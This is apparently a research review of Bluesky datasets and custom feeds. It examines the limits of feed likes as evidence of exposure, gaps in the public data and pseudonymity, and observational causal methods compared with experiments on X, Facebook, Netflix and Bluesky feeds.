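Failla and Rossetti also describe the posts collected from the 11 feeds as the feeds' full output, which is doubtful. Balduf and colleagues found that most feeds return posts only from the past one to seven days. Three feeds (BlackSky, News and Science) account for 96% of the dataset's feed posts. The other eight have 6,130 posts between them, and one of these, a feed for historians called What's History, has only 161. The small files probably contain only the posts that the feeds' servers still returned in March 2024.

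### Likes, bookmarks and subscribers

Bluesky users can show interest in a feed by liking it, which is public, or by bookmarking it, which is private and adds the feed to their home screen. Bluesky's developer reference page *app.bsky.actor.getPreferences* lists saved feeds among an account's "private preferences", which only the logged-in account can read.

In the preprint of their paper, Failla and Rossetti called the 18,324 feed likes "bookmarks". The published version calls them likes, but its conclusion still refers to users who "subscribed" to the feeds, and the file is still named feed_bookmarks.csv. The download page, Failla and Rossetti's *Bluesky Social Dataset* (2025), still lists the "time of bookmarking". Anyone who starts there could easily mistake the file for a list of people who had the feeds on their home screens.

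The number of likes a feed has may differ greatly from its number of readers, because someone can like a feed as a thank-you and never open it again, or read it every morning without liking it. One creator Zhou and colleagues interviewed runs a community feed with more than 10,000 likes and said that it had to serve "a million people at once" during major events. Nobody outside that feed can check the figure, but even a tenth of it would mean many readers for each like.

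Feed likes are also rare. If every feed like in the dataset came from a different account, the share of accounts that had liked one of the 11 feeds would be:

18,324 ÷ 4,099,699 = 0.45%

The true share is lower, because a person who liked three of the feeds counts three times, and some likes may have come from people who joined after the crawl. At least 99.5% of the accounts therefore have no recorded connection to any of the 11 feeds, although some of these users must have read the feeds.

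### Why a like on a post says little about the feed

The likes on the feeds' posts are far more numerous. The News feed shows headlines from verified news organisations. Its posts drew 2,115,322 likes, while the feed itself had 1,314:

2,115,322 ÷ 1,314 ≈ 1,610

If the people who liked the feed had given all of those likes, each would have liked about 1,610 headlines on average. Most of the likes much more likely came from people who found the headlines elsewhere. The 42,112 posts came from only 75 accounts. Balduf and colleagues report that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* each had more than 200,000 followers on Bluesky, and those followers can see the papers' headlines in the Following feed without opening the News feed. Reposts and the Discover feed can bring the headlines to more people.

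These routes look the same in the records. Suppose a user opens the News feed, scrolls past 30 headlines and likes one. The dataset would contain one row for the like, with ID numbers for the user, the newspaper and the post, plus the time. The row would be identical if the user had found the headline in Following or through a friend's repost. The 29 headlines that the user saw and ignored would leave no row.

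The mismatch is smaller for feeds with less famous authors. Posts in the #Disability feed drew 4,657 likes, and the feed itself had 1,244. But a smaller mismatch doesn't show that the likes came through the feed, since they may have come from the authors' friends and followers.

The post likes also need checking before use. Failla and Rossetti report that one post in the Science feed had 250,600 likes, about a quarter of the feed's total. Quelle and Bovet, who collected likes from the whole network a few weeks later, found no post with more than 102,123. Duplicate rows in the file are a more likely explanation for the difference than most of the post's likes disappearing in between.

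### What the dataset lacks

The dataset's largest gap is the lack of an impression log. Each time someone opens a feed, the feed's program produces an ordered list of posts, but neither the request nor the list becomes public. The dataset therefore shows that a post belonged to the News feed, but not who saw it, on which day, or how high it appeared in the list.

The feed's operator does receive the requests. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds*, part of the current guide to Bluesky's underlying technology, describes an optional function that also sends the operator the likes, shares and other reactions users give while reading the feed. Only the operator receives this information, and the 2024 dataset contains none of it.

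The dataset also lacks the Following feed, though researchers could partly rebuild it by collecting posts from the accounts a person followed and sorting them by time. But the dataset doesn't date follows, so a reconstruction of someone's feed for October 2023 would include accounts the person didn't follow until February 2024. It would also omit every account outside the sample. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show how far down the person scrolled.

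Discover is missing for a different reason. It is personalised, so it has no single output to copy. Balduf and colleagues tried to collect the posts of personalised feeds using accounts with no activity, and received nothing. Discover was the most popular feed on Bluesky at the time, with 16,132 likes in Quelle and Bovet's list, more than three times as many as any other feed. It was then called For You, a name that in 2026 belongs to a different feed by another developer, so researchers who identify feeds by name could confuse the two.

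The dataset also lacks the rules that the 11 feeds use to select posts. The preprint gives the feeds' public descriptions, but a researcher could not reproduce GreenSky, a climate feed, from its description as a big list of climate accounts "filtered loosely for keywords". Without the rules, a researcher cannot tell whether a post is absent because the feed excluded it or because its server had already discarded it.

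The dataset also includes no survey of users. It does include labels from a language model, which classified the tone of 129 million English posts as negative, neutral or positive. These labels could show whether users write more negatively after a political event, but they don't measure affective polarisation. A post mourning an earthquake is negative but not hostile to anyone, and a cheerful joke mocking an opponent may be labelled positive.

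The Bluesky dataset records in detail who wrote what, who answered or shared it, and who followed whom, which makes it very useful for studying how posts spread. Failla and Rossetti also suggest using it to measure the effect of exposure to a feed, by comparing a person's activity before and after they liked the feed. This comparison would suffer from selection bias, and it would treat the date of the like as the start of exposure, although the person may have read the feed for months beforehand or never opened it again.

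### Later collections

Other teams have since covered more of the network, but none of their collections includes impressions.

| Collection | Data up to | Accounts | Feeds | Posts collected from feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failla and Rossetti | March 2024 (likes to April) | 4.1 million | 11 | 168,563 |
| Balduf and colleagues | May 2024 | 5.5 million | 40,398 | 21.5 million |
| Quelle and Bovet | May 2024 | About 5 million | 39,639 | None |
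| Smith and colleagues | October 2025 | 39.7 million | None | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | January 2026 | 33.2 million | 88,302 | 3.7 million |

Quelle and Bovet downloaded the full public record of nearly every account, including every like on a post or a feed. These records fill the largest gap in the likes data. Of about five million users, 139,033 (2.8%) had shown public interest in custom feeds by liking at least one.

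The Bluesky dataset paper reports an average of two likes per feed and more than fourteen per person who liked feeds, but its own totals show that these averages are swapped. Dividing 295,902 feed likes by 139,033 people gives 2.1 likes per person, so fourteen must be the average per feed. That implies that only about 20,000 of the 39,639 feeds had any likes. The error matters for research on how people choose feeds, because two likes reveal much less about a person's preferences than fourteen.

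*A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2026) maps who follows whom across the whole network, with 39.7 million accounts and 2.4 billion follows. Each follow has a date, so a researcher can rebuild most of the list of accounts a person followed on a given day. The list would lack accounts the person had since unfollowed, because the team collected only follows that still existed in autumn 2025. The published data include no posts or feed likes.

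Zhou and colleagues made the most recent count of feeds. They searched 33.2 million accounts in January 2026 and found 97,719 feeds, of which 88,302 returned usable data. For each of these, they recorded everyone who had liked the feed, up to 500 of its latest posts, and the people who had liked or replied to those posts.

The researchers report a median of three subscribers per feed, counting anyone who liked a feed as a subscriber. They chose likes as the best available substitute because Bluesky does not reveal who has pinned or viewed a feed. The median covers only the 49,069 feeds with at least one like. The other 39,233 have none, so the median for all 88,302 is lower, probably one.

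The same substitution affects the finding that 79% of feeds had no "active consumers". An active consumer had to like the feed and also like one of its recent posts. This excludes someone who read the feed daily without liking it, but includes someone who liked the feed once and later liked one of its posts in the Following feed. The figure is good evidence that few people publicly engage with most custom feeds, but weak evidence about how many read them.

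Feed likes have remained uncommon as the network has grown. Zhou and colleagues counted 1,319,921 likes across feeds, although one table labels this total as unique subscribers. If every like came from a different person, about 4% of the accounts they searched would have liked a feed. The real share must be smaller because some people like several feeds.

Likes are also concentrated on a few feeds. In January 2026, only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes, and one had 50,757. Nine of the 11 feeds in the 2024 dataset had already passed 1,000 likes when Bluesky was far smaller, so they were unusually popular. Findings about them may not apply to the thousands of feeds with only a handful of likes.

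### Pseudonyms and the right to removal

Failla and Rossetti did not ask the four million account holders for permission. They argue that everything they collected was public under Bluesky's privacy policy, and that Bluesky offered no way to make a profile private. They replaced usernames with numbers, removed the addresses of posts, rounded times to the minute and left out profile texts and pictures.

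The data are pseudonymous, not anonymous. The files contain the full text of posts, so anyone could search Bluesky for a distinctive sentence and find its author if the post were still online. The follow network carries a smaller risk because it contains no text, but Smith and colleagues accept that a determined person could still identify its users. They argue that this would take about as much effort as collecting the public data again, and their licence forbids attempts to identify users.

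European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for research. *Bluesky Social Dataset* lists an email address for removal requests and says the dataset will be updated monthly if necessary, with access to earlier versions restricted. These measures do not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Deleting a post on Bluesky does not remove it from the dataset, so users who want their posts removed have to know that the dataset exists and write to its creators.

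The same page is wrong to state that the dataset holds nothing about people who had not posted by 21 March 2024, if the crawl found their accounts. The list of follows covers all 4.1 million accounts, including the 1.7 million that had never posted. The entries for those 1.7 million are only pairs of numbers, but they still show whom each account followed.

Pseudonyms also make the datasets hard to combine. Each team assigned its own numbers, so account 512 in one dataset is a different person from account 512 in another. Researchers could not match the dated follows from *A Blue Start* to the 2024 post histories without identifying people, so they would have to download both kinds of record from Bluesky again.

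## Estimating a feed's effect from people's choice of it

Failla and Rossetti believe that comparing people's activity before and after they like a feed could, in principle, reveal the effects of exposure "in a controlled way". This method needs neither volunteers nor the company's help, and it could cover a year of ordinary behaviour, whereas most experiments last a few weeks.

Comparing a person's activity before and after they choose a feed controls for very little on its own, because people also post more or less as the news changes and as their friends join or leave the network. Economists have worked on this kind of problem for decades, and their methods offer the best chance of estimating a feed's effect from people's choice of it.

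### The strongest version of the design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reading GreenSky, the climate feed, makes people post more about climate. People who like the feed ("likers") may post more afterwards only because a climate summit has begun, so the researcher needs a comparison group of people who did not like it. Before the like, the two groups should resemble each other in how long they have used Bluesky, how often they post, what they write about and whom they follow. Exact matches on so many traits are rare, so researchers usually estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with that history would like the feed, and compare likers with non-likers who have similar scores.

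The researcher then calculates a "difference in differences":

effect = (likers after − likers before) − (matched users after − matched users before)

The matched users' change estimates how much the likers would have changed without the feed. Subtracting it from the likers' change removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as the summit. Constant differences between the groups also cancel, because the formula compares each group with its own past. The result is correct only if several assumptions hold.

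| What has to be true | How it could fail on Bluesky |
|---|---|
| Without the feed, the likers' posting would have changed by as much as the matched users' did | A flood makes someone care about climate, so they look for a climate feed |
| People start reading the feed when they like it | Someone reads it every day for months before liking it |
| The matched users do not read the feed | Anyone can read a feed without liking it |
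| One person's reading does not change what other people post | A liker reposts an article from the feed, and a matched user comments on it |
| The feed does not affect who keeps posting | Some likers find the feed depressing and leave Bluesky |

The researcher can partly test whether the groups would have changed equally by looking further back. If their climate posts rose and fell together for six months before the like, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so. If the likers' posts were already increasing faster, the comparison is unsound. Passing this test proves less than failing it, because the assumption concerns the months after the like, which the test doesn't cover.

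Researchers can also compare people who found the feed at different times. Some users discover GreenSky in June and others in September, so the September group can serve as the comparison for July and August. Everyone in the analysis is then someone who eventually likes a climate feed, which deals with any lasting difference that the matching missed. This works best when people find the feed by accident, for example because a popular account mentions it, and fails if a change in their interests led them to it.

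In the Bluesky dataset, 516 of the News feed's 1,314 likes came in October 2023, including 126 on 21 October. Failla and Rossetti suspect a link to the war in Gaza. If they are right, the war sent people to the News feed and also gave them a reason to post about the news, whether or not they opened the feed.

### Two effects that leave the same record

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A researcher counts how many climate posts GreenSky's likers and their matched users write each month.

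| | Before the like | After the like | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likers | 2.0 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| Matched users | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

The apparent effect is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 extra climate post a month. This is correct if only the feed made the likers differ from the matched users after the like.

Now suppose that each liker had just become more interested in climate, perhaps after a flood in their town or a new job, and that this interest prompted the like. Suppose that the interest alone would have added 0.7 posts a month. Without the feed, the likers would then have gone from 2.0 to 2.9 (0.2 from the general rise and 0.7 from their new interest), so the feed added only 0.3. Every number in the table would be the same, but the estimate would be more than three times too large.

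Matching and the check of earlier trends would not reveal the error. The new interest had not yet appeared in anyone's posts, so the likers and the matched users had identical histories. Using later likers as the comparison would not help either, since in July the people who will like the feed in September have not yet had their flood. More data would make the estimate of 1.0 more precise but would not remove the error.

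Researchers can at least report how strong the hidden influence would have to be to explain the whole result. Here, it would have to add 1.0 post a month. Whether a rise of that size is plausible is a judgement about people's lives, and Bluesky's records are not enough to make it.

### Unseen reading, silent users and unspoken opinions

The example so far assumes that people began reading the feed when they liked it. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) reviews twenty years of papers from a leading conference on social media research. Its discussion of causal methods distinguishes engaging with a post about counselling from reading it, and both from receiving counselling. A feed like is even weaker evidence of reading, because it is not attached to any particular post.

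Mistakes about who reads the feed, and when, mostly make its effect look smaller. If half of the likers never opened GreenSky again, an average effect of 0.3 posts would mean an effect of 0.6 on those who did. If some had already been reading it for months before liking it, the "before" figure would include part of the effect. Matched users who read the feed without liking it would also raise the figure that the researcher subtracts. Because these errors can lower the estimate while rising interest raises it, the researcher cannot treat 1.0 as an upper limit.

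A feed's operator can tell when each person read it, because each request identifies the reader. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed of posts about academic papers, analyses only people who had visited the feed at least five times and had not opted out. These people still chose to visit, so a new interest could explain both their visits and their posts.

The design also needs people who post. The 42% of accounts that had never posted have no posts to compare before and after the like, although silent readers may well be a feed's main audience. Failla and Rossetti report that only 22% of the users who posted had 150 days or more between their first and last posts. A study that needs three months on each side of the like would therefore lose more than three quarters of posting users and cover less than 13% of all accounts. The lost users might respond quite differently from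 the long-standing, talkative users who remain.

This problem also arises outside Bluesky. All participants in the X experiment used the platform at least several times a month, but Gauthier and colleagues found that 47% of them posted less than once a week.

Even for people who post constantly, posts are a poor measure of attitudes. A person who already worried about the climate may post more because the feed supplies articles to share, without changing their mind. A sceptic may post more to argue. Affective polarisation is even harder to detect, since someone who grows colder towards the other party may never write about it. A researcher could count hostile posts about opponents, but a change in that count might mean only that the feed changed what people think it is acceptable to write.

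### Two studies that used the Bluesky dataset

Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cultivation*, used the dataset to ask whether people's writing comes to resemble the feeds they engage with. They studied News, Science and Blacksky, a feed centred on Black users. For each feed, they compared people who had engaged with it with people who never had, before and after the date of first engagement. They gave each person who had never engaged a placebo date drawn from the engaged users' dates.

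The matching used more than 500 traits from at least 30 days before the engagement, including posting frequency, length of time active, most-used phrases and the kinds of emotional and analytical words people chose. The researchers sorted users into 15 bands by propensity score and compared people within each band. Compared with matched users, people who engaged with a feed afterward wrote more formally and moved closer to that feed in style and meaning. The association was deepest for Blacksky, where it included changes in pronouns and emotional language.

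Pal and colleagues present this as causal evidence that feeds shape how people write, but their definition of exposure makes that hard to accept. They counted a person as exposed from the first time that person liked, shared, replied to or wrote a post that appeared in the feed, or liked the feed itself. They call this definition conservative, but it includes people who interacted with the post after finding it somewhere else.

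The dataset's totals indicate how large that group could be. The matched sample for News has 66,113 exposed users, but only 1,314 people ever liked the News feed, so at least 98% of the sample counted as exposed because of a post. The share was at least 97% for Blacksky and 92% for Science. The study may well have measured what happens when people start to interact with newspapers, scientists or a community of Black users. Such people would probably begin to write like their new contacts even without a feed generator.

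The placebo dates create another difference between the groups. An exposed user was certainly active on the day of first engagement, but a matched user's placebo date may fall in a month when they had almost stopped using Bluesky. The two sets of dates were also distributed differently over time. For the Science feed, the share of dates that had already passed differed between the groups by up to 19 percentage points, which could matter because Bluesky opened to the public during the study period.

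Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, applied a similar design to wellbeing. They matched 81,345 users who had engaged with the News feed's posts to 83,711 who had not. Engagement with news was associated with more signs of depression, stress and anxiety in people's writing, but also fewer signs of loneliness and more interaction with others.

Before matching, exposed users had written an average of 460 comments each, and the others 49. A gap like this is expected if exposure depends on activity, because people who comment more are far more likely to comment on a news headline at some point. Matching can correct for past activity, but not for a burst of activity that begins on the day of the first engagement, which would look like a social benefit of news.

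The measures of wellbeing also came entirely from text. The researchers used programs trained to recognise posts from Reddit communities for people with depression, anxiety and similar problems. The programs are about 90% accurate at that task. But a person discussing a war or redundancies may use many of the same words without being ill, so the increase might partly reflect a change in what people wrote about.

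"Bookmarking" the News feed had a far stronger association with poor wellbeing than commenting or quoting. This variable must come from the dataset's misleadingly named file of feed likes. It would then describe at most 1,314 people, less than 1% of the 148,680 users who had engaged with the feed's posts before matching.

### People who had already chosen a feed on X

Gauthier and colleagues recorded which feed each participant on X already used before randomly assigning them to one, which gives a rare chance to check what people's own choice of feed reveals about its effect. Some participants were assigned to the feed they already used, 1,918 to the algorithmic feed and 626 to the chronological one. They resemble the people an observer without an experiment would have seen. That observer would have compared the two groups and might have attributed the difference to the algorithm.

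The published averages allow the same comparison. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points. Each effect is the result on the algorithmic feed minus the result on the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Stayed on chronological feed | Gap between them | Effect on people who started on chronological feed | Effect on people who started on algorithmic feed |
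|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 43.3 | 37.8 | 5.5 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | 23.4 | 19.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Did not view Zelensky positively | 41.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 9.8 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| Followed political activists | 12.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

For the three attitudes, the gap is close to the effect of switching the algorithm on, but far from the algorithm's effect on people who already used it, which was about zero. The observer would have been roughly right about the quarter of participants who did not already use the algorithm and wrong about the three quarters who did.

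The same gap can contain two quite different mixtures of effect and selection bias. It equals the effect on chronological users plus the difference that would remain if both groups used the algorithmic feed. It also equals the effect on algorithmic users plus the difference that would remain if both used the chronological feed. For opinions of Zelensky, the averages give:

7.6 = 7.5 + 0.1

7.6 = 0.8 + 6.8

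(The published effect on chronological users is 7.4 instead of 7.5 because of rounding.) The algorithm's effect accounts for almost all of the gap in one calculation and almost none in the other. Both calculations use numbers that only the experiment provides.

The estimate from people's choice of feed matched the effect of switching the algorithm on because people who had long used the algorithm held about the same views as people who had used it for seven weeks. The algorithm's effect may have levelled off by then, but the match could equally be a coincidence of who uses which feed. The chronological users were older and more likely to be white, traits that usually go with more conservative views in the United States, but they were also more educated, which usually goes with more liberal views. These differences and others that nobody measured may have cancelled out, and there is no reason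 to expect them to do so on another platform or in another year.

Matching people on such traits would probably not help. Gauthier and colleagues used these traits to predict which feed each person had started on, but the predictions did not identify who would respond to switching feeds.

The three similar results are also weaker support than they seem, because the answers came from the same people in the same weeks. Each of the three gaps has a margin of error of roughly three to four and a half points, so the true gap on the Trump investigations could be close to zero. For the accounts people followed, which Bluesky's public logs do record, the gap was at most half the effect of switching the feed on. These samples were smaller and the shortfall may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that logs of follows would have revealed the effect.

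### Checking estimates against experiments

One case of agreement or disagreement proves little, so researchers have tested methods like matching against many experiments at once. They set aside an experiment's randomised control group and check whether the remaining records lead to the same answer as the full experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde did this for a job-training programme in 1986. Later researchers argued for years over whether matching could recover the programme's effect, because the result depended heavily on which trainees they included, as Eckles and Bakshy (2017) recount in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*.

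Observational methods have done much better in medicine than in online advertising, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning. It cites reviews that found good agreement between randomised trials and well-designed observational studies from the 1980s and 1990s. Perhaps they agree because a patient's notes often include the reasons for a treatment.

Advertising is the closer comparison for feeds. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 Facebook advertising experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. In each, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group that could see the advertisement and a control group that could not. In a typical experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. The others did not log in at the right time, did not scroll far enough, or belonged to audiences for which another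 advertiser won the automatic auction.

The researchers then ignored the control group. Within the test group, they compared people who had seen the advertisement with people who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each person. These included age, interests, recent activity, earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would respond. They tried a matching method of the kind Pal and colleagues used, and a newer method, double machine learning, which models both who sees the advertisement and who responds to it.

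They expressed the results as "lift". If 105 of the people who saw an advertisement bought the product, and 100 would have bought it anyway, the lift is 5%.

| Response to the advertisement | Median lift in the experiments | Estimate from double machine learning | Estimate from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
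| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Matching overstated the median lift by six to thirteen times. Its estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in 89% of the 1,673 comparisons, compared with 75% for double machine learning. Both methods did relatively well when campaigns aimed at new customers and when fewer people in the test group had seen the advertisement, because the unexposed people were then a better comparison group.

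Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Facebook selects the people who see an advertisement in billions of separate auctions, and it does not keep all the details of each one. A researcher studying Bluesky has even less to work with. Facebook knew exactly who had seen each advertisement and had recorded its own predictions, which were a large part of why those people saw it, but nobody recorded why a Bluesky user went looking for GreenSky. The multiples do not carry over to feeds, since advertisers pay to reach likely buyers, but the error probably runs in the same direction, because people also look for feeds on subjects they are about to discuss.

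Eckles and Bakshy report a much more encouraging result, also from Facebook. They studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes a person share it too, using an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid a small percentage of such posts. People shared a link 0.130% of the time after seeing a friend's post and 0.019% when Facebook had hidden it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million cases in which people had not been shown a link for ordinary reasons.

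| Adjustment | Estimated increase in sharing |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely |
| 3,719 traits, including six months of sharing from every popular website | 7.4 times |
| Experiment | 6.8 times |

Without any adjustment the estimate was 320% too high, because friends like similar things and would often have found the same links independently. Adjusting for age and gender alone still left it 231% too high. Also adjusting for how many links the person had shared from the same website in the previous six months reduced the error to 31%. After adjusting for all 3,719 traits, the remaining difference from the experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

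A person's past sharing from a website worked so well because it directly measures their taste for that website. The method failed where there was little past sharing to use. For the least popular fifth of websites, every version of the estimate had about the same large error. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their result should not reassure researchers studying new or rare behaviours.

On Bluesky, the comparable information would be a person's earlier posts about climate. That could work for someone who has posted about it every week for a year. But among users who posted at all, the median wrote eight posts across all subjects, and half had fewer than 50 days between their first and last post. Someone with a new interest in a subject would also have no history of posting about it. Eckles and Bakshy's outcome had another advantage, because the platform records every share, whereas no platform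 has a six-month record of a user's feelings about the opposing party.

Newer work succeeds by using experiments or known probabilities instead of trying to reconstruct people's reasons afterwards. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) uses 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta to learn how ordinary campaign records relate to true effects, then predicts the effects of campaigns that had no experiment. The predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in how many extra responses each dollar bought, compared with 19% for the industry's usual method, which credits the last advertisement a buyer clicked on in the past week. The practical gain was smaller, as decisions based on the predictions differed from decisions based on experiments in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for the usual method. Doing the same for feeds would require hundreds of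 experiments, and researchers have run only a handful.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes how Netflix estimates how much each row of titles on its homepage adds to viewing. The method takes into account the probability that Netflix's system would show a row. To check the estimates, Netflix removed rows in 11 randomised tests and measured the loss in viewing. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results, which is impressive, although 11 tests is a small number. Another approach, which *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* attributes to Chan and colleagues (2026), compares similar posts in successive snapshots of a feed to see whether a post gets more engagement after it moves up. This approach studies the effect of ranking, so the comparison does not involve the user's choice of feed. It can measure how ranking affects posts' engagement, but not how it affects readers'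 opinions.

Agreement with an experiment also has limits as validation. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) describes methods that compare experimental and observational estimates within subgroups, a harder test because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average. It also cites work showing fundamental limits on how far any trial can confirm an observational result. A match on X in 2023 would not establish that the same method works for Bluesky's GreenSky feed.

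The Netflix method needs both an impression log and a record of how likely the system was to show each item, and Bluesky's public data include neither. Nobody knows whether someone who liked GreenSky had a 1% or a 90% chance of finding it. A feed's operator could create both records by logging each visit and randomly choosing what some readers see.

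## Testing audit methods on Bluesky's open feeds

Some Bluesky feed operators already log which posts they sent to which reader, a record that X and TikTok keep closed, and give random groups of readers different versions of a feed. Researchers can use such records to check audit methods. They can study a feed as if they were outsiders, then compare their results with the operator's records.

### Who can see what

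Anyone can ask Bluesky's server for the posts currently in a custom feed. If the feed is the same for everybody, the server returns the list its readers get at that moment, so a researcher can learn what it contains without sock puppets or volunteers. Personalised feeds are harder to collect. For example, Paper Skygest, a feed of posts about academic papers, gives visitors who aren't logged in a default list drawn from its recommendations to a random batch of users.

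Besides each reader's requests, the operator has been able to receive private reports from Bluesky since October 2025 of what people do while reading the feed. In the code of Witchsky, a modified version of Bluesky's app, the reports available to outside operators include likes, replies, presses of the "show more" and "show less" buttons, and each post that appears on the screen. According to a comment in the code, sending views is acceptable because an operator could already infer nearly all of them from readers' requests for further pages. Clicks on links and profiles are reported only to Bluesky's own feeds.

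| Record | Outside researcher | Feed's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in a feed that is the same for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Posts sent to one reader of a personalised feed | Usually not | Yes |
| Who opened the feed, and when | No | Yes |
| Posts that appeared on the reader's screen | No | Yes, if the operator collects the app's reports |
| Likes, reposts and replies | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a like came from inside the feed | No | Yes, if the operator collects the app's reports |
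| Clicks on links and profiles | No | No |

A log of feed requests still differs from what users saw. According to *Paper Skygest*, Bluesky sometimes loads a feed that the user never looks at, and it removes some posts, such as deleted ones, before displaying the feed. A few accounts also request feeds implausibly often. Excluding them cut Paper Skygest's total from 1.53 million to 1.07 million sessions.

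### Identical posts in 1,366 feeds

In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied whether feeds treat the same text equally when different people post it, using only the access that everyone has. From February to April 2026, they requested the top 50 posts of public feeds about every ten minutes. After discarding incomplete lists, they had 297,093 lists from 1,366 feeds.

They then looked for posts by different authors with exactly the same text. Such posts formed a matched set for a given list if they all existed when the feed returned the list, were no more than seven days old, and were published within two hours of one another. Differences in position within a set therefore could not come from the wording, the feed or the time the feed returned the list, and age could explain little of them. The researchers found 64,853 sets in 250 of the feeds. Most were headlines, fan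 hashtags and greetings, often from paired accounts that publish the same text in parallel.

In 33% of the sets, one copy was on the list and another was not. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing from the list. Narrowing the two-hour window to 30 minutes reduced the average gap between paired copies by only about a sixth.

Wang and Singhal scored each copy as 1 divided by its position on the list, or zero if it was not listed, and compared the copies within each set. New authors, meaning those whose posts the feed had not returned earlier in the researchers' records, scored 0.061 lower for the same text. A drop of that size would take a post from fourth place (0.25) to between fifth and sixth (0.19). When a new author was compared with one whose posts the feed had returned before, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. New authors who had more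 followers than the other author still lost 74% of these comparisons.

The penalty remained no matter which single feed the researchers left out. It shrank to 0.049 when they controlled for which copy arrived first, so feeds that drop repeated posts do not account for it. None of 304 media and format features, such as whether a post had an image, had a detectable association with position.

These results are associations because Wang and Singhal did not know most of the feeds' rules. Their matching ensured that each copy was recent enough to appear, but did not ensure that the feed accepted posts from its author. A news feed that takes posts only from approved organisations would always exclude a stranger's copy of a headline, and the stranger would count as a new author, so the penalty would come from a deliberate and perhaps sensible rule. In a feed that ranks posts by likes, the same penalty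 could arise because authors who had appeared before had gained an audience that liked their later posts. Wang and Singhal liken the pattern to the popularity loops of centralised platforms, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

Their records also began in February, so an author whom a feed had featured throughout January could initially be counted as new. Asking operators for their rules would settle some of this with little effort. To settle the rest, researchers could have new and established accounts publish the same text in random order.

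### Paper Skygest and the effect of position

Wang and Singhal measured posts' positions on a list, not how many people saw each post. Sophie Greenwood and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech, who run Paper Skygest, can come much closer to measuring exposure because they log each visit and the posts they sent. Their feed shows posts about research from accounts the reader follows, newest first. About 1,000 people used it each day between March and September 2025.

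Greenwood and Garg combined this log with the public record of likes. Readers were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first in their feed as one that had never appeared above fifth. The difference was larger for reposts.

Paper Skygest lists posts chronologically, so the difference cannot come from an algorithm putting the most appealing posts first. But the first post is also the newest, and readers may prefer fresh posts. The researchers point out that readers may also open the feed just after a friend announces a paper, in order to respond. The analysis counted only likes within 30 seconds of a visit, which favours posts at the top of the feed, though longer windows gave the same pattern.

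The researchers cite a cleaner test of position, based on lists of new working papers emailed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation. The people who compiled the emails regarded the order as random, but papers listed first got 33% more views and 27% more citations. Position probably matters on Paper Skygest too, but the fourfold difference there may be partly due to age and timing.

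Randomising the order would separate these effects, and the feed's software can already give each reader a different ranking. By November 2025, Greenwood and Garg were showing a random subset of readers a version that included reposts and quoted posts.

The software also saves the first 30 posts that each version would have shown a reader, including versions the reader did not get. Researchers can therefore compare exposure across versions, which an ordinary impression log does not allow. For example, they could count how many posts by little-known scientists each version would have shown the same person at the same moment. Finding out how the person would have reacted to those posts requires an experiment.

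### What the operator of For You can see

For You recommends posts based on likes instead of follows. It finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they have liked recently. An independent developer known as Spacecowboy runs it on a gaming computer in a living room. Spacecowboy reports in *Serving the For You Feed* that about 72,000 people load it each day. About a million Bluesky accounts like something on a given day. Zhou and colleagues report that For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky in 2026.

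Likes are public, so outsiders can see much of how the For You feed works. On its test page, anyone can enter any account and see what the feed would recommend to it, check why it recommends a particular post, and change settings such as the penalty for popular posts.

Spacecowboy also has logs of the posts that the feed returned to readers, the ones they then liked, and each press of "show more" or "show less", and uses these logs to compare versions of the feed. In a test that ran for more than a month and ended in April 2026, the new version drew 5.2% fewer "show less" presses and 5.7% more "show more" presses.

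Connected Places' *atproto news you might've missed last month* (2025) recounts an earlier test in which Spacecowboy moved popular posts down the feed for a week. "Show less" presses fell by 8.3%, while likes rose by only 0.24%. Of the two, only likes are public, so someone with only the public record would have missed the clearest sign that readers preferred the change.

### Puppets on a feed with a known rule

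Researchers could test sock puppets by building accounts that imitate particular readers of For You, recording what the feed recommends to those accounts, and comparing this with the operator's log of what the readers received. No one appears to have published such a comparison for Bluesky.

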